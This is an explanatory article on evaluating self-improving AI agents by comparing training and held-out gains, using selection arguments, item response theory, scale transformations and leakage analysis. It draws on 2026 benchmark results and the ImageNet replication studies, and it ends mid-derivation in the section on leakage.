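# Comparing Held-Out and Training Gains to Check Generalisation in Self-Improving Systems

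## The two gains and what a fair split predicts

A self-improving system is an AI that changes its own weights, prompts, memory, tools or code in response to its results on tasks. In much of the work from 2026, the language model stays fixed and the system rewrites the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A coding agent might read the logs of its failed attempts, add a line to its instructions, run the tasks again, and keep the line if it passes more of them. After a few dozen rounds, its score on those tasks has usually risen. To find out whether it has become better at the work or only at those tasks, researchers compare its gain on them with its gain on held-out tasks, which it did not use to improve itself.

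The comparison needs two sets of tasks. The training set contains the tasks whose results the system may use to improve or to choose between versions of itself. The held-out set contains tasks whose content and results play no part in improvement or selection. Many researchers also keep a "validation" set for choosing between versions, but it does not count as held out because its results affect that choice. The baseline is the unimproved system's score on a given set. The training gain is the final score minus the baseline on the training set, and the held-out gain is the same subtraction on the held-out set. The gain difference, D, is the held-out gain minus the training gain.

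Take an invented agent that edits spreadsheets, with 100 tasks in each set:

| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 50% |
| Final score | 60% | 65% |
| Gain | +20 points | +15 points |

Here D is 15 − 20 = −5 points. If the final held-out score were 75%, the held-out gain would be 25 points and D would be +5, meaning the agent had improved more on tasks it never learned from than on the tasks it practised.

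Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* and call D "retention". They study agents that keep rewriting a "skill", a stored procedure or piece of code that the agent loads before each task. When a skill has a positive training gain, they interpret retention of zero or more as the whole gain carrying over to new tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a testbed built on games, makes a similar distinction without the subtraction. It counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on material the system never encountered during refinement, and as task fitting to the extent that it is limited to the training instances.

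Held-out tasks can come from the same source as the training set (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which tests agents on chess, Go and Hex, measures performance on both kinds, along with the training score, at every checkpoint, and uses harder play as the out-of-distribution case. Unless otherwise noted, D below refers to in-distribution tasks.

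### The rule of thumb

The rule examined here is that if D is positive, one should suspect an easier test set before claiming unusually strong generalisation. It conflicts with Piao and colleagues' reading of a positive D as a full pass. The rule seems to have no canonical published statement about gains, since what people have written concerns scores, and it is best taken as practitioners' lore.

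An early example comes from the user forum of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Another user replied to Gowdham (2017), *Training accuracy is lesser than validation accuracy*, with two hypotheses: either the test set was easier or biased in some way, or the software averaged training accuracy over a whole pass through the data but measured validation accuracy at the end, when the model was better. Chadha (2020), *Training Loss > Validation Loss?*, gives a longer list that also includes leaked data and regularisation methods such as dropout, which make a network perform worse during training only. The nearest thing to a formal statement is second-hand, and comes from a question about a generative-models paper in *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers. According to the reference answer, the gap between training and test scores is non-negative when both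 sets share a distribution, and can turn negative when the test data are simpler.

In other documented cases, the suspicion proved right. *Panini* (2026), a paper on a grammar for robot designs, reports a trained model that made smaller errors on held-out designs than on new designs from the training templates. The cause was a single hard operation, a tool rotation, which occurred only in a training template. The held-out designs were also shorter, but the gap remained among designs of equal length (four steps), where the error was 0.1705 on the training templates and 0.0118 on the held-out ones. In *ABD* (2026), a logic benchmark, the imbalance is deliberate. An adversarial filter makes the examples that the model sees harder but is not applied to the held-out examples, so some models can score higher on the held-out side.

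All of this is about levels, and a higher held-out score is a different thing from a higher held-out gain. The two are linked by an identity:

final held-out score − final training score = D + (held-out baseline − training baseline)

In the spreadsheet example, the left side is +5 points because the agent ends at 65% on held-out tasks and 60% on training tasks. D is −5, but the final scores hide the weaker held-out improvement because the held-out set was 10 points easier from the start. A harder held-out set can instead make overfitting look worse than it is. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet edits, Piao and colleagues found that every existing method scored 17.5 to 30 points lower on test tasks than on training tasks. The agent with no skill also scored 15 points lower, and subtracting that gap leaves a D between −2.5 and −15.

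So the rule for scores does not carry over directly to gains. If a test set is easier by the same number of points before and after the improvement, that has no effect on D. An easier test set can make D positive only if the same improvement adds more points on easier tasks, which depends on the baseline scores.

### Why D should be zero or negative

A short argument about selection gives a reason to treat a positive D as odd. The argument assumes a fair split, in which an evaluator draws both sets at random from one source of tasks, scores them the same way, and keeps the held-out set away from the system. Textbook definitions make a similar assumption. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) defines generalisation error for training and test sets drawn independently from the same distribution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cautions that the true gap compares training error with expected error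 over the whole distribution, which test error only estimates.

Suppose the system chooses from a fixed list of candidate harnesses, written before the training tasks were drawn. Candidate i has a true score μ(i), which is its average score over the whole source of tasks. Its training score is T(i) and its held-out score is H(i). Since the training and held-out tasks are both drawn at random from that source, T(i) and H(i) each equal μ(i) on average. The system picks the winner w, the candidate with the highest training score. E[·] is the average over many repetitions of the whole process, with fresh draws each time.

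1. In every repetition the winner's training score is at least as high as the training score of the truly best candidate, because the winner has the highest training score of all. Averaging gives E[T(w)] ≥ max μ(i).
2. No candidate has a true score above the best true score, so max μ(i) ≥ E[μ(w)].
3. The held-out tasks had no influence on which candidate won. The winner's held-out score therefore equals its true score on average: E[H(w)] = E[μ(w)].

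Together these give E[T(w)] ≥ max μ(i) ≥ E[H(w)]. The unimproved system b did not have to win anything, so its expected score is μ(b) on both sets and the two baselines cancel. What remains is

E[D] = E[H(w)] − E[T(w)] ≤ 0.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the candidates are or how the noise is distributed. Equality holds if the system has only one candidate, or if one candidate is so much better than the rest that the system always selects it. The inequality applies to averages, so a single run on a fair split can produce a positive D by luck, and often will when the held-out set is small.

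The condition that tasks come from the same source is stricter than it sounds. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that three image classifiers stayed within 0.8 points of their original test accuracy after researchers reshuffled CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into five new random splits. The same models lost 4.1 to 8.7 points on a newly collected test set meant to match the old one. Random splitting gives the equality that the proof requires, but collecting tasks later that are meant to be similar may not, and the error can go in either direction.

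The requirement that the winner came top on the training set also fails in practice. Piao and colleagues let every method choose its final skill on validation tasks. On RBioBench, a benchmark of R programming that the team built, the method SkillOpt chose a skill that scored 15.0% on the training tasks, against 42.5% with no skill. On the Clinical test tasks it scored 58.8%, the same as the baseline. D is therefore +27.5 points, even though the skill improved nothing. The team's count of retained gains excludes such cases by requiring a positive training gain, and anybody who reports D alone should require the same.

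The largest departure from the proof is that real self-improving systems write their candidates after seeing the training tasks. Step 1 then no longer holds, because T(i) does not average out to μ(i) for a candidate fitted to those tasks. This usually pushes D further below zero. Piao and colleagues quote an edit that changed "create a summary file when one is required" into an instruction to create one for every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

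But the expected D can be positive even when the split is fair and the held-out set is untouched. Suppose a source has two kinds of task in equal numbers, and a system writes a harness that solves only the kind that is rarer in its training set. It scores a little under 50% in training and 50% on average on held-out tasks, so if both baselines are zero, the expected D is positive. This example is contrived, but a milder version is more plausible. A system that works from its own failures aims its edits at the training tasks it finds hardest, and such an edit could fix ordinary tasks elsewhere before it fixes the one that prompted it. An earlier edit in the same SkillOpt run, which added general checks on files and table dimensions, raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10.

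### How large selection inflation gets

Selection inflation is the amount by which a winner's training score overstates its true ability because the system picked it for that score. This amount can be calculated.

If 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 50% and are scored on 100 training tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 100 scores will be on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top candidate should score about 62.5% on the training set. Its expected held-out score is still 50%. If the baseline also has a true success rate of 50%, the evaluator should expect a training gain of about 12.5 points from selection alone, a held-out gain of zero and a D of about −12.5.

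The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 7.7 points with ten to about 16 with a thousand. It falls faster with the number of tasks, since four times as many tasks halve the standard error and therefore the inflation. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because variants of one harness share most of their text and tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 it would be about 6 points instead of 12.5.

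Running each candidate several times on the same tasks removes only part of the problem. It averages out luck between runs, but not the advantage of a candidate that happens to suit the particular training tasks.

### The ordinary direction in 2026 results

In most published results, the held-out gain is smaller than the training gain, sometimes by a wide margin. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that keeps a population of harness variants around a fixed model, edits them, and lets the better-scoring ones continue. In one experiment, the system evolved on 94 training tasks from TerminalWorld, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers then froze the harness and tested it once on 41 other tasks. The score on the training subset rose from 0.505 to 1.000, while the number of held-out tasks solved rose from 25 to 28, a gain of 7.3 percentage points.

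Simple subtraction gives a D of about −42 points. Zhang and colleagues quote a gap of 31.7 points, which compares the two final scores. The two figures differ by the baseline term of the identity above, since the unimproved harness already scored about 10 points higher on the held-out tasks than on the training subset. Both figures are rough, because the training subset changed during the search and was used only for screening, so 0.505 and 1.000 may not describe the same tasks.

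The held-out gain is uncertain. An exact McNemar test, which considers only tasks that one version solved and the other did not, gives p = 0.45, so chance could easily produce three extra tasks. The same procedure with a different model, GPT-5.5, also added three tasks (20 to 23), which is mildly encouraging. However, a separate harness from before the TerminalWorld search also solved 28 of the 41, so the team does not claim that searching on TerminalWorld improves every starting harness. The experiment does show that a perfect training score can come with only a small gain on held-out tasks.

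Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied a harder kind of learning, in which agents started with no stored experience and could learn only from failed attempts, without being told they had failed. The team ran three self-improvement methods and ten models across four environments. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had prompted the update, and the team periodically tested a frozen copy of the agent on held-out tasks.

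On four websites from WebArena-Verified, a web-navigation benchmark, the agents recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, but most configurations finished at or below their starting score on held-out tasks. The small model Qwen3.5-4B fell from 25.93% to 7.41% on the Reddit site, or from seven of 27 tasks solved to two. Extending the task stream to 800 household tasks in another environment, ALFWorld, did not produce sustained held-out gains either. There were exceptions in WebShop, a simulated store, where the mean score of Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt rose from 21.64% to 32.18%.

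This is good evidence about held-out performance but not a clean measurement of D. The training streams contained only tasks that the model had already failed three times, while Zhao and colleagues did not filter the held-out tasks this way. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it three times running in 73% of cases, and will still have a one-in-ten chance of solving it on the next try without learning anything. Some of the recovery must therefore be chance. In a more telling follow-up, the team kept only the stored lessons that human reviewers had verified as correct. Even these lessons generally did not help with other tasks. They improved recovery in all five configurations tested, but in four of them the held-out score finished at or below the score with no stored experience.

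Piao and colleagues offer the broadest sample. Of the 21 skills from existing methods that improved on their training tasks, 16 had a negative D, of which 13 kept part of the gain on test tasks and 3 kept none. The other five had a D of zero or more. For four of them, D calculated from the published scores is between 0.1 and 0.4 points, which is effectively zero. The fifth, a skill from a method called EvoSkill on RBioBench Clinical, had a D of +3.4 only because the test set has fewer tasks. It solved one more of the 40 training tasks, a gain of 2.5 points, and one more of the 17 test tasks, a gain of 5.9 points.

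The same arithmetic applies when D is near zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports gains of 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, and its authors consider a coincidence unlikely. The gains amount to nine training cases and two held-out cases, so one more or one fewer held-out case would have moved D from −0.6 to about +4.7 or −5.8. The result is consistent with a fair split, but it is weak evidence that the two gains match precisely.

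Gains tend to shrink as the test moves further from the training tasks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), SkillOpt and another method, SkillGrad, beat the baseline on episodes close to their training conditions but fell below it on transfer episodes. SkillBoost gained on both, but its gain on transfer episodes was about a third as large.

### When D comes out positive

A large positive D stands out against this background, and the recent literature contains some. Piao and colleagues propose GSO, a method that stores a guide to writing skills and writes a fresh skill for each task. Its D is positive on five of six benchmarks: +20 points on SpreadsheetBench, +17.5 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, +16.7 on a visualisation benchmark, and between 12 and 13 on each part of RBioBench. Its D is −5.2 on the sixth, HealthBench.

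The rule of thumb does not explain these figures. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent with no skill solved 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks, so by that measure the test set was harder. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified (30.0% and 17.5%) and, narrowly, of the visualisation benchmark. GSO may transfer unusually well because it discards the task-specific details that other methods keep. However, it also checks its own output at test time and can retry once, while the no-skill agent does neither. If the training scores came from runs without the retry, the two gains would come from different procedures.

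DarwinX also reports a positive case on WebArena-Infinity, a browser benchmark. The harness evolved on 300 synthetic tasks scored by a language model, and the final test used 1,260 real tasks scored by deterministic checks. On the synthetic tasks, the score rose from 19.7% to 38.4% at the better of two reported intermediate checkpoints. On the real tasks, it rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. This 49.5-point gain is large, but comparing it with the synthetic gain reveals little about generalisation because the tasks, the scorer and the harness version all differ.

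A positive D therefore has several possible causes. The same improvement may raise scores more on the held-out tasks, which is the case the rule of thumb is meant for. Information about those tasks may have leaked to the system or to whoever selected its final version. The difference may be noise from a small number of tasks, or the two gains may rest on different scorers, numbers of attempts or ways of choosing the training tasks. The search may have selected the final version on something other than the training score. Or the system may have learned something general that helps more on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks.

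## How task difficulty changes the size of a gain

A held-out set can be easier than a training set in two senses. The unimproved system may have a higher baseline score on it, or the same improvement may add more points to the score. A set that is easier in one sense is often not easier in the other. For example, if an agent already solves 95% of a test set, the set is very easy in the first sense, but no improvement can add more than 5 points.

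Only the second sense can explain a positive D, because each gain subtracts its own baseline. The baselines are still a clue, because they show where each set starts between 0% and 100%, which affects how many points an improvement can add.

### The logistic model

Item response theory, a framework from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model of 1960, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) and other recent papers apply to language models. If a system has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the probability that the system solves the task is

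p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

The probability of success, p, depends only on the difference between a system's ability and the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The same task can therefore be hard for one system and easy for another. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) warns against using a task's average failure rate as its difficulty, because that rate also depends on how capable the tested models were.

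Suppose an improvement raises a system's ability from 0 to 1:

| Task difficulty | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 (hard) | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| b = 0 (middling) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| b = −2 (easy) | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points |

If the training tasks are hard (b = 2) and the held-out tasks are middling (b = 0), D is +8.1 points. The rule of thumb is right in this case, because the held-out set's lower difficulty is enough to make its gain larger. But if the training tasks are middling and the held-out tasks are easy (b = −2), D is −15.9 points. An easier held-out set produces the larger gain only when the training tasks are hard and the held-out tasks are closer to middling. A very easy held-out set shrinks the gain and can hide a real improvement.

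If the tasks within each set are equally difficult and the improvement raises ability by the same amount on both sets, the sum of the training baseline and the final held-out score shows which case applies. An easier held-out set has the larger gain exactly when this sum is below 100%, and a harder one does when it is above 100%. The sum is 85% (11.9 + 73.1) in the first example and 145.3% (50.0 + 95.3) in the second. The check works because the gain is greatest when the scores before and after average 50%, and shrinks at the same rate whether the tasks get easier or harder from there.

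Which tasks gain the most also depends on the size of the improvement. If ability rises from 0 to 3 instead of from 0 to 1, the hard tasks gain 61.2 points and the middling ones only 45.3, because scores on the middling tasks approach the maximum. After a very large improvement, a positive D may therefore mean that the test set is harder.

### Sets with the same baseline and different gains

Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, and two sets with the same baseline can show very different gains for the same increase in ability. Suppose every task in one set has difficulty 0, while half the tasks in another have difficulty 4 and half have difficulty −4. A system with ability 0 scores 50% on both. When its ability rises to 1, it gains 23.1 points on the first set but only 2.0 on the second, because it already solved nearly all the easy tasks and still fails nearly all the hard ones. If the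 second set were used for training and the first held out, D would be about +21 points, and comparing the baselines alone would not reveal the problem.

Tasks can also differ in how sharply success depends on ability. The two-parameter version of the model multiplies θ − b by a number a, called discrimination. With a = 2, a task of difficulty 0 goes from 50% to 88.1% as ability rises from 0 to 1, a gain of 38.1 points instead of the 23.1 with a = 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested the simpler assumption of equal discrimination across items on eight benchmarks and rejected it on every one. Within each benchmark, the fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten.

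A third version adds a floor for guessing. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a system that guesses at random scores about 25%, so ability can affect only the remaining three quarters of the scale. Every gain in the table above would shrink by a quarter, so 23.1 points would become 17.3. A training set of multiple-choice questions and a held-out set of open questions could produce a positive D for this reason alone.

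Baseline scores are a useful first measure of difficulty, but they cannot establish that two task sets are equally responsive to improvements in the system. To establish this, an evaluator needs results for individual tasks, ideally from several systems of different ability.

### HarnessBank's seven benchmarks

In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) report enough scores to apply these ideas to a real self-improving system. A task agent runs on a fixed model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a second agent reads the task agent's failures and rewrites the task agent's harness. The system picks the harness with the highest training score, and the researchers then test it on held-out tasks. Each score is the average success rate over three attempts per task.

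| Benchmark | Training score | Test score | Test gain ÷ training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 37.7 → 44.0 | 36.1 → 45.4 | 148% |
| GDPval (knowledge work) | 73.6 → 82.0 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 110% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 78.4 → 91.1 | 54.3 → 66.0 | 92% |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 30.7 → 46.8 | 16.9 → 30.8 | 86% |
| AppWorld (controlling apps) | 51.9 → 69.7 | 41.3 → 56.7 | 86% |
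| LiveCode (code generation) | 64.6 → 85.6 | 58.1 → 71.8 | 65% |
| SWE-bench (bug fixing) | 55.4 → 69.3 | 47.4 → 52.6 | 37% |

Luo and colleagues call the last column "retention", although Piao and colleagues use that word for the difference D. A ratio above 100% corresponds to a positive D. Two of the seven benchmarks have a positive D, Terminal-Bench 2 (+3.0 points) and GDPval (+0.8), contrary to the proof that D should be zero or negative on average.

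Neither of these test sets was easier in the everyday sense. The unimproved agent scored lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks, by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2 and almost 30 points on GDPval. The same was true of all seven benchmarks, so someone applying the rule of thumb would not find a higher test baseline on any of them.

Luo and colleagues do not treat the ratio of held-out to training gain as a test of generalisation, because it divides one noisy estimate by another and a small training gain inflates it. On Terminal-Bench 2, the held-out gain exceeded the training gain by 3 points, which gives a ratio of 148% because the training gain was only 6.3 points. On LiveCode, where the training gain was 21.0 points, the same excess would have given 114%. The team bases its claim of generalisation on the held-out gains themselves, which passed its significance threshold on six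 benchmarks. It calls the SWE-bench result preliminary because the test set had only 26 tasks.

### The same gains on two other scales

Even without noise, the ratio would compare points gained at different places on the scale. Two other measures are meant to correct for this. Headroom closed is the gain divided by the distance from the baseline to the best possible score, taken here as 100%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a point gained there counts for more than a point gained near 50%. The logistic model motivates this second measure because its log-odds of success equal θ − b, ability minus difficulty, so when ability rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on every task, whatever its difficulty.

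Applied to HarnessBank's published scores, the measures give the following, with the training figure first in each pair:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Headroom closed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 / 9.3 | 10.1% / 14.6% | 0.26 / 0.39 |
| GDPval | 8.4 / 9.2 | 31.8% / 16.3% | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7 / 11.7 | 58.8% / 25.6% | 1.04 / 0.49 |
| BrowseComp+ | 16.1 / 13.9 | 23.2% / 16.7% | 0.69 / 0.78 |
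| AppWorld | 17.8 / 15.4 | 37.0% / 26.2% | 0.76 / 0.62 |
| LiveCode | 21.0 / 13.7 | 59.3% / 32.7% | 1.18 / 0.61 |
| SWE-bench | 13.9 / 5.1 | 31.2% / 9.7% | 0.60 / 0.21 |

On GDPval, the test gain is larger than the training gain in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. The training score started at 73.6%, which left less room to rise, while the test score rose past 50%, in the range where a given change in log-odds adds the most points. If the log-odds had risen as much on the test tasks as on the training tasks, the test score would have gained 12.2 points, reaching about 55.9%, but it gained only 9.2. GDPval therefore looks like an ordinary case of partial transfer, in which the harder test set made the held-out gain look larger than it would have on tasks as easy as the training set.

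On Terminal-Bench 2, the test gain still exceeds the training gain on both scales. The two baselines were so close that the difference between them hardly affects the comparison, and the same calculation predicts a test gain of 6.2 points when the actual gain was 9.3. However, the excess may amount to only about three successful attempts. The published percentages fit a split of 53 training tasks and 36 test tasks, with three attempts per task. If that was the split, the new harness added ten successful attempts in each set, and adding only seven on the test set would have made the two gains about equal.

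BrowseComp+ changes in the other direction. Its test gain was smaller than its training gain in points and relative to headroom, but larger in log-odds, because the test score started at 16.9% and log-odds give extra weight to gains near the bottom of the scale. Using only points or only log-odds gives two positive results among the seven benchmarks, but the pairs differ.

None of these corrections accounts for the mix of tasks inside each set, which may matter here because the tasks were not all split at random. Luo and colleagues took GDPval and four of the other benchmarks from the collection described in *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where every test task must share at least one reusable procedure, such as a debugging routine, with a training task. Gao and colleagues also used the scores of unimproved models to keep tasks that every model already solved or every model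 failed from dominating the test set. An improvement adds the fewest points on such tasks, so limiting their number should make the test set more responsive to improvement and push D upwards.

How far this applies to HarnessBank is unclear, because the two papers split SWE-bench differently (101 training and 26 test tasks in HarnessBank, 87 and 56 in EvoAgentBench). This cannot explain the result on Terminal-Bench 2, which does not come from that collection.

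### Larger gains on harder image sets

Image classification produced a well-known case of the same pattern several years earlier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had led researchers to overfit them. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. The models lost accuracy on the new images, but differences between models grew. On CIFAR-10, the relation was roughly

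new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

The 95% confidence interval for the CIFAR-10 slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.19. On both datasets, each point gained on the original test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new, harder one. For example, between the older network cudaconvnet and the best model tested, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 9.9 points on the original images (88.5% to 98.4%) and by 18.0 points on the new ones (77.5% to 95.5%).

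These gains are from one model to another, not from a system improving itself. The original test set serves as the training set here, because researchers had used its results to choose their models. If those choices had overfitted the original images, later models should have shown diminishing returns on the new ones, with a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found the opposite and concluded that the new images were somewhat harder. Later work has largely kept this interpretation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy drop to a change in the distribution of images and notes that the models kept their ranking.

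The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. The best model was so close to 100% on the original CIFAR-10 images that its last few percentage points raised its log-odds a great deal. Between the same two networks, log-odds rose by 2.08 on the original set and by 1.82 on the new one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) fitted the whole relation in log-odds and obtained slopes of 0.83 for CIFAR-10 and 0.92 for ImageNet, so by this measure progress was slightly smaller on the new images. The straight line also fitted better on this scale, with R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) rising from 0.981 to 0.998 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.996 for ImageNet. The preserved ranking of models still counts against serious overfitting, but one would expect a harder test set to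 produce a slope above 1 in percentage points anyway.

Recht and colleagues offered a small model of how such straight lines might arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulties of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Undoing Φ gives the "probit" scale, which behaves almost like log-odds. On that scale, a rise in skill from s₁ to s₂ produces a gain of (s₂ − s₁)/√(σ² + 1). The average difficulty μ has dropped out and only the spread σ remains. The two senses of "easier" thus separate cleanly: μ sets the baseline, while σ sets how much the test set responds to a given improvement on this scale. A slope below 1 would mean that difficulties are more spread out in the new set than in the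 original. The team presents the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

The same study shows how easily a test set's difficulty can change by accident. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how many crowd workers had to agree that an image showed its label. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match that set's level of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the strictest.

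*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later traced part of the drop to the matching procedure. The procedure estimated each image's level of agreement from about ten workers. Matching on these noisy estimates unintentionally made the test harder by letting in images with lower true agreement. When the researchers repeated the matching with fewer workers per image, accuracy fell further.

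### How far the straight lines hold

If gains on one set reliably predicted gains on another, an evaluator could compare a self-improving system with the usual relation instead of expecting D to be zero. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how common such relations are, using more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was almost exactly a linear function of accuracy on the original ones (R² of 0.995 over 1,060 models), and similar lines appeared for satellite images and pose estimation. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line without changing the line. This is the closest parallel to a system that improves over time, although these were classifiers learning from labelled images, not agents editing their harnesses.

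One clear exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays curved even on the probit scale when the data contain spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the right answer in one group of examples but not in another. A self-improving system that learns to rely on such features could be far from any line fitted to other systems.

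A good straight-line fit also does not prove that the probit or log-odds scale is correct. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two straight segments to ordinary ImageNet accuracies and obtained an R² within 0.0004 of the probit fit's. The data support some kind of bend near the ends of the scale but do not show exactly which kind.

### What each scale assumes

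Comparing gains in points assumes that an improvement adds the same number of points whatever a set's baseline score. This cannot be true in general, because a set at 95% has no room for a gain of 10 points. It would be true if a new tool let the system solve one kind of task that it had never solved before and that made up a tenth of both sets. Both scores would then rise by up to 10 points, whatever their baselines.

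Comparing headroom closed between the two sets relies on the assumption that an improvement repairs the same share of failures in both, which is natural for some harness edits. HarnessBank's most frequent fix was for turns in which the model used up its reasoning budget and returned nothing. The new harness recovered from these by turning extended reasoning off. If such turns caused the same share of failures in both sets, and the fix worked equally well on them, headroom closed should be the same in both. Calculating it also requires knowing the highest possible score. If faulty checks made a tenth of the GDPval training tasks impossible, that score would be 90%, and the headroom closed in training would be 51% instead of 32%.

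Comparing gains in log-odds assumes that an improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on this property to cancel out a question's difficulty when it compares a model's performance on the same question in two languages. Difficulty does not cancel out in the same way for the average score of a mixed set. In the earlier example, with half the tasks at difficulty 4 and half at −4, ability rose by 1 on every task, but the log-odds of the average score rose by only 0.08. Log-odds are also infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, so DarwinX, which has a perfect training score, has an infinite training gain on this scale.

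Changing the scale cannot recover information that a test never collected. *Robustness of statistical methods* simulated two groups with a real difference between them and pushed their scores towards the floor or the ceiling. The measured difference shrank towards zero, even after a logit (log-odds) transformation.

Headroom and log-odds measures of a gain differ most at low scores. Going from 1% to 2% and going from 98% to 99% are equal gains in log-odds (0.70 each), but the first closes about 1% of the headroom and the second closes half. This is why transfer on BrowseComp+, which has a low test baseline, looks strong in log-odds but weak as a share of headroom.

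### When the choice of scale matters

If the range covered by one gain contains the range covered by the other, the choice of scale does not affect which gain is larger. On Terminal-Bench 2, the test score rose from 36.1% to 45.4%, while the training score rose from 37.7% to 44.0%. The test gain covers the whole range of the training gain, so it is larger on any common scale where a higher percentage counts as a higher score. On GDPval, the test range lies entirely below the training range, so either gain can be the larger, depending on which part of the scale is stretched.

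Psychologists call it a crossover interaction when one line on a graph starts below another and ends above it. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* cites Loftus's argument that non-crossover interactions depend on the scale of measurement and that a suitable transformation can remove them. It adds that experimental psychologists largely overlook this problem.

The same problem can occur in machine-learning results. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared models' scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with their scores on four new test sets. In ordinary percentages, the slopes of new-set scores against SQuAD scores were 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, so gains looked larger on three of the four new sets than on SQuAD. On the probit scale, the slopes were 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, all below 1.

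A crossover rules out the explanation that D is positive because the two sets sit at different points on a shared scale. But the test set's score could still rise more for the same gain in ability, either because its tasks are less spread out in difficulty or because success on them depends more sharply on ability. The published averages for Terminal-Bench 2 aren't enough to check this, though scores for individual tasks might be.

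The same problem of choosing a scale arises with drug combinations, where two effects may add up on one scale but not on another. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for scores with a floor and a ceiling, and results on at least two scales when the choice is uncertain, which is sensible here too. Four of HarnessBank's benchmarks show a smaller gain on the test tasks than on the training tasks on all three measures. For GDPval and BrowseComp+, which gain is larger depends on the measure. Only Terminal-Bench 2 has a larger test gain that still needs an explanation.

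## How leakage within the same distribution raises held-out gains

Leakage is any path by which information about the held-out tasks reaches the system, or the people or programs that select its final version. It can raise the held-out gain even when both sets come from one source of tasks and are equally difficult, so it is a possible explanation when D is positive. But the best-known kind, copies of training tasks in the held-out set, does not normally make D positive, because it only moves the held-out gain towards the training gain. If leakage does make D positive, the held-out set may contain a larger share of familiar tasks, the model may have stored some of the answers before the run, or someone may have chosen the final version by its held-out score.

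### Near-duplicates and shared templates

Suppose a spreadsheet agent practises on a request to total sales by region, and a held-out task is the same request with different region names. The agent can save the formula from the first task and reuse it in the second. This near-duplicate leaves the training gain unchanged but raises the held-out gain, because the agent has in effect already practised on the held-out task.

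Let G be the training gain, C the gain on held-out tasks that are not copies, and c the share of held-out tasks that are copies. If the copies are a random sample of the training tasks, and the system does as well on a copy as on the original, then

held-out gain = c·G + (1 − c)·C

Subtracting the training gain leaves

D = (1 − c)(C − G)

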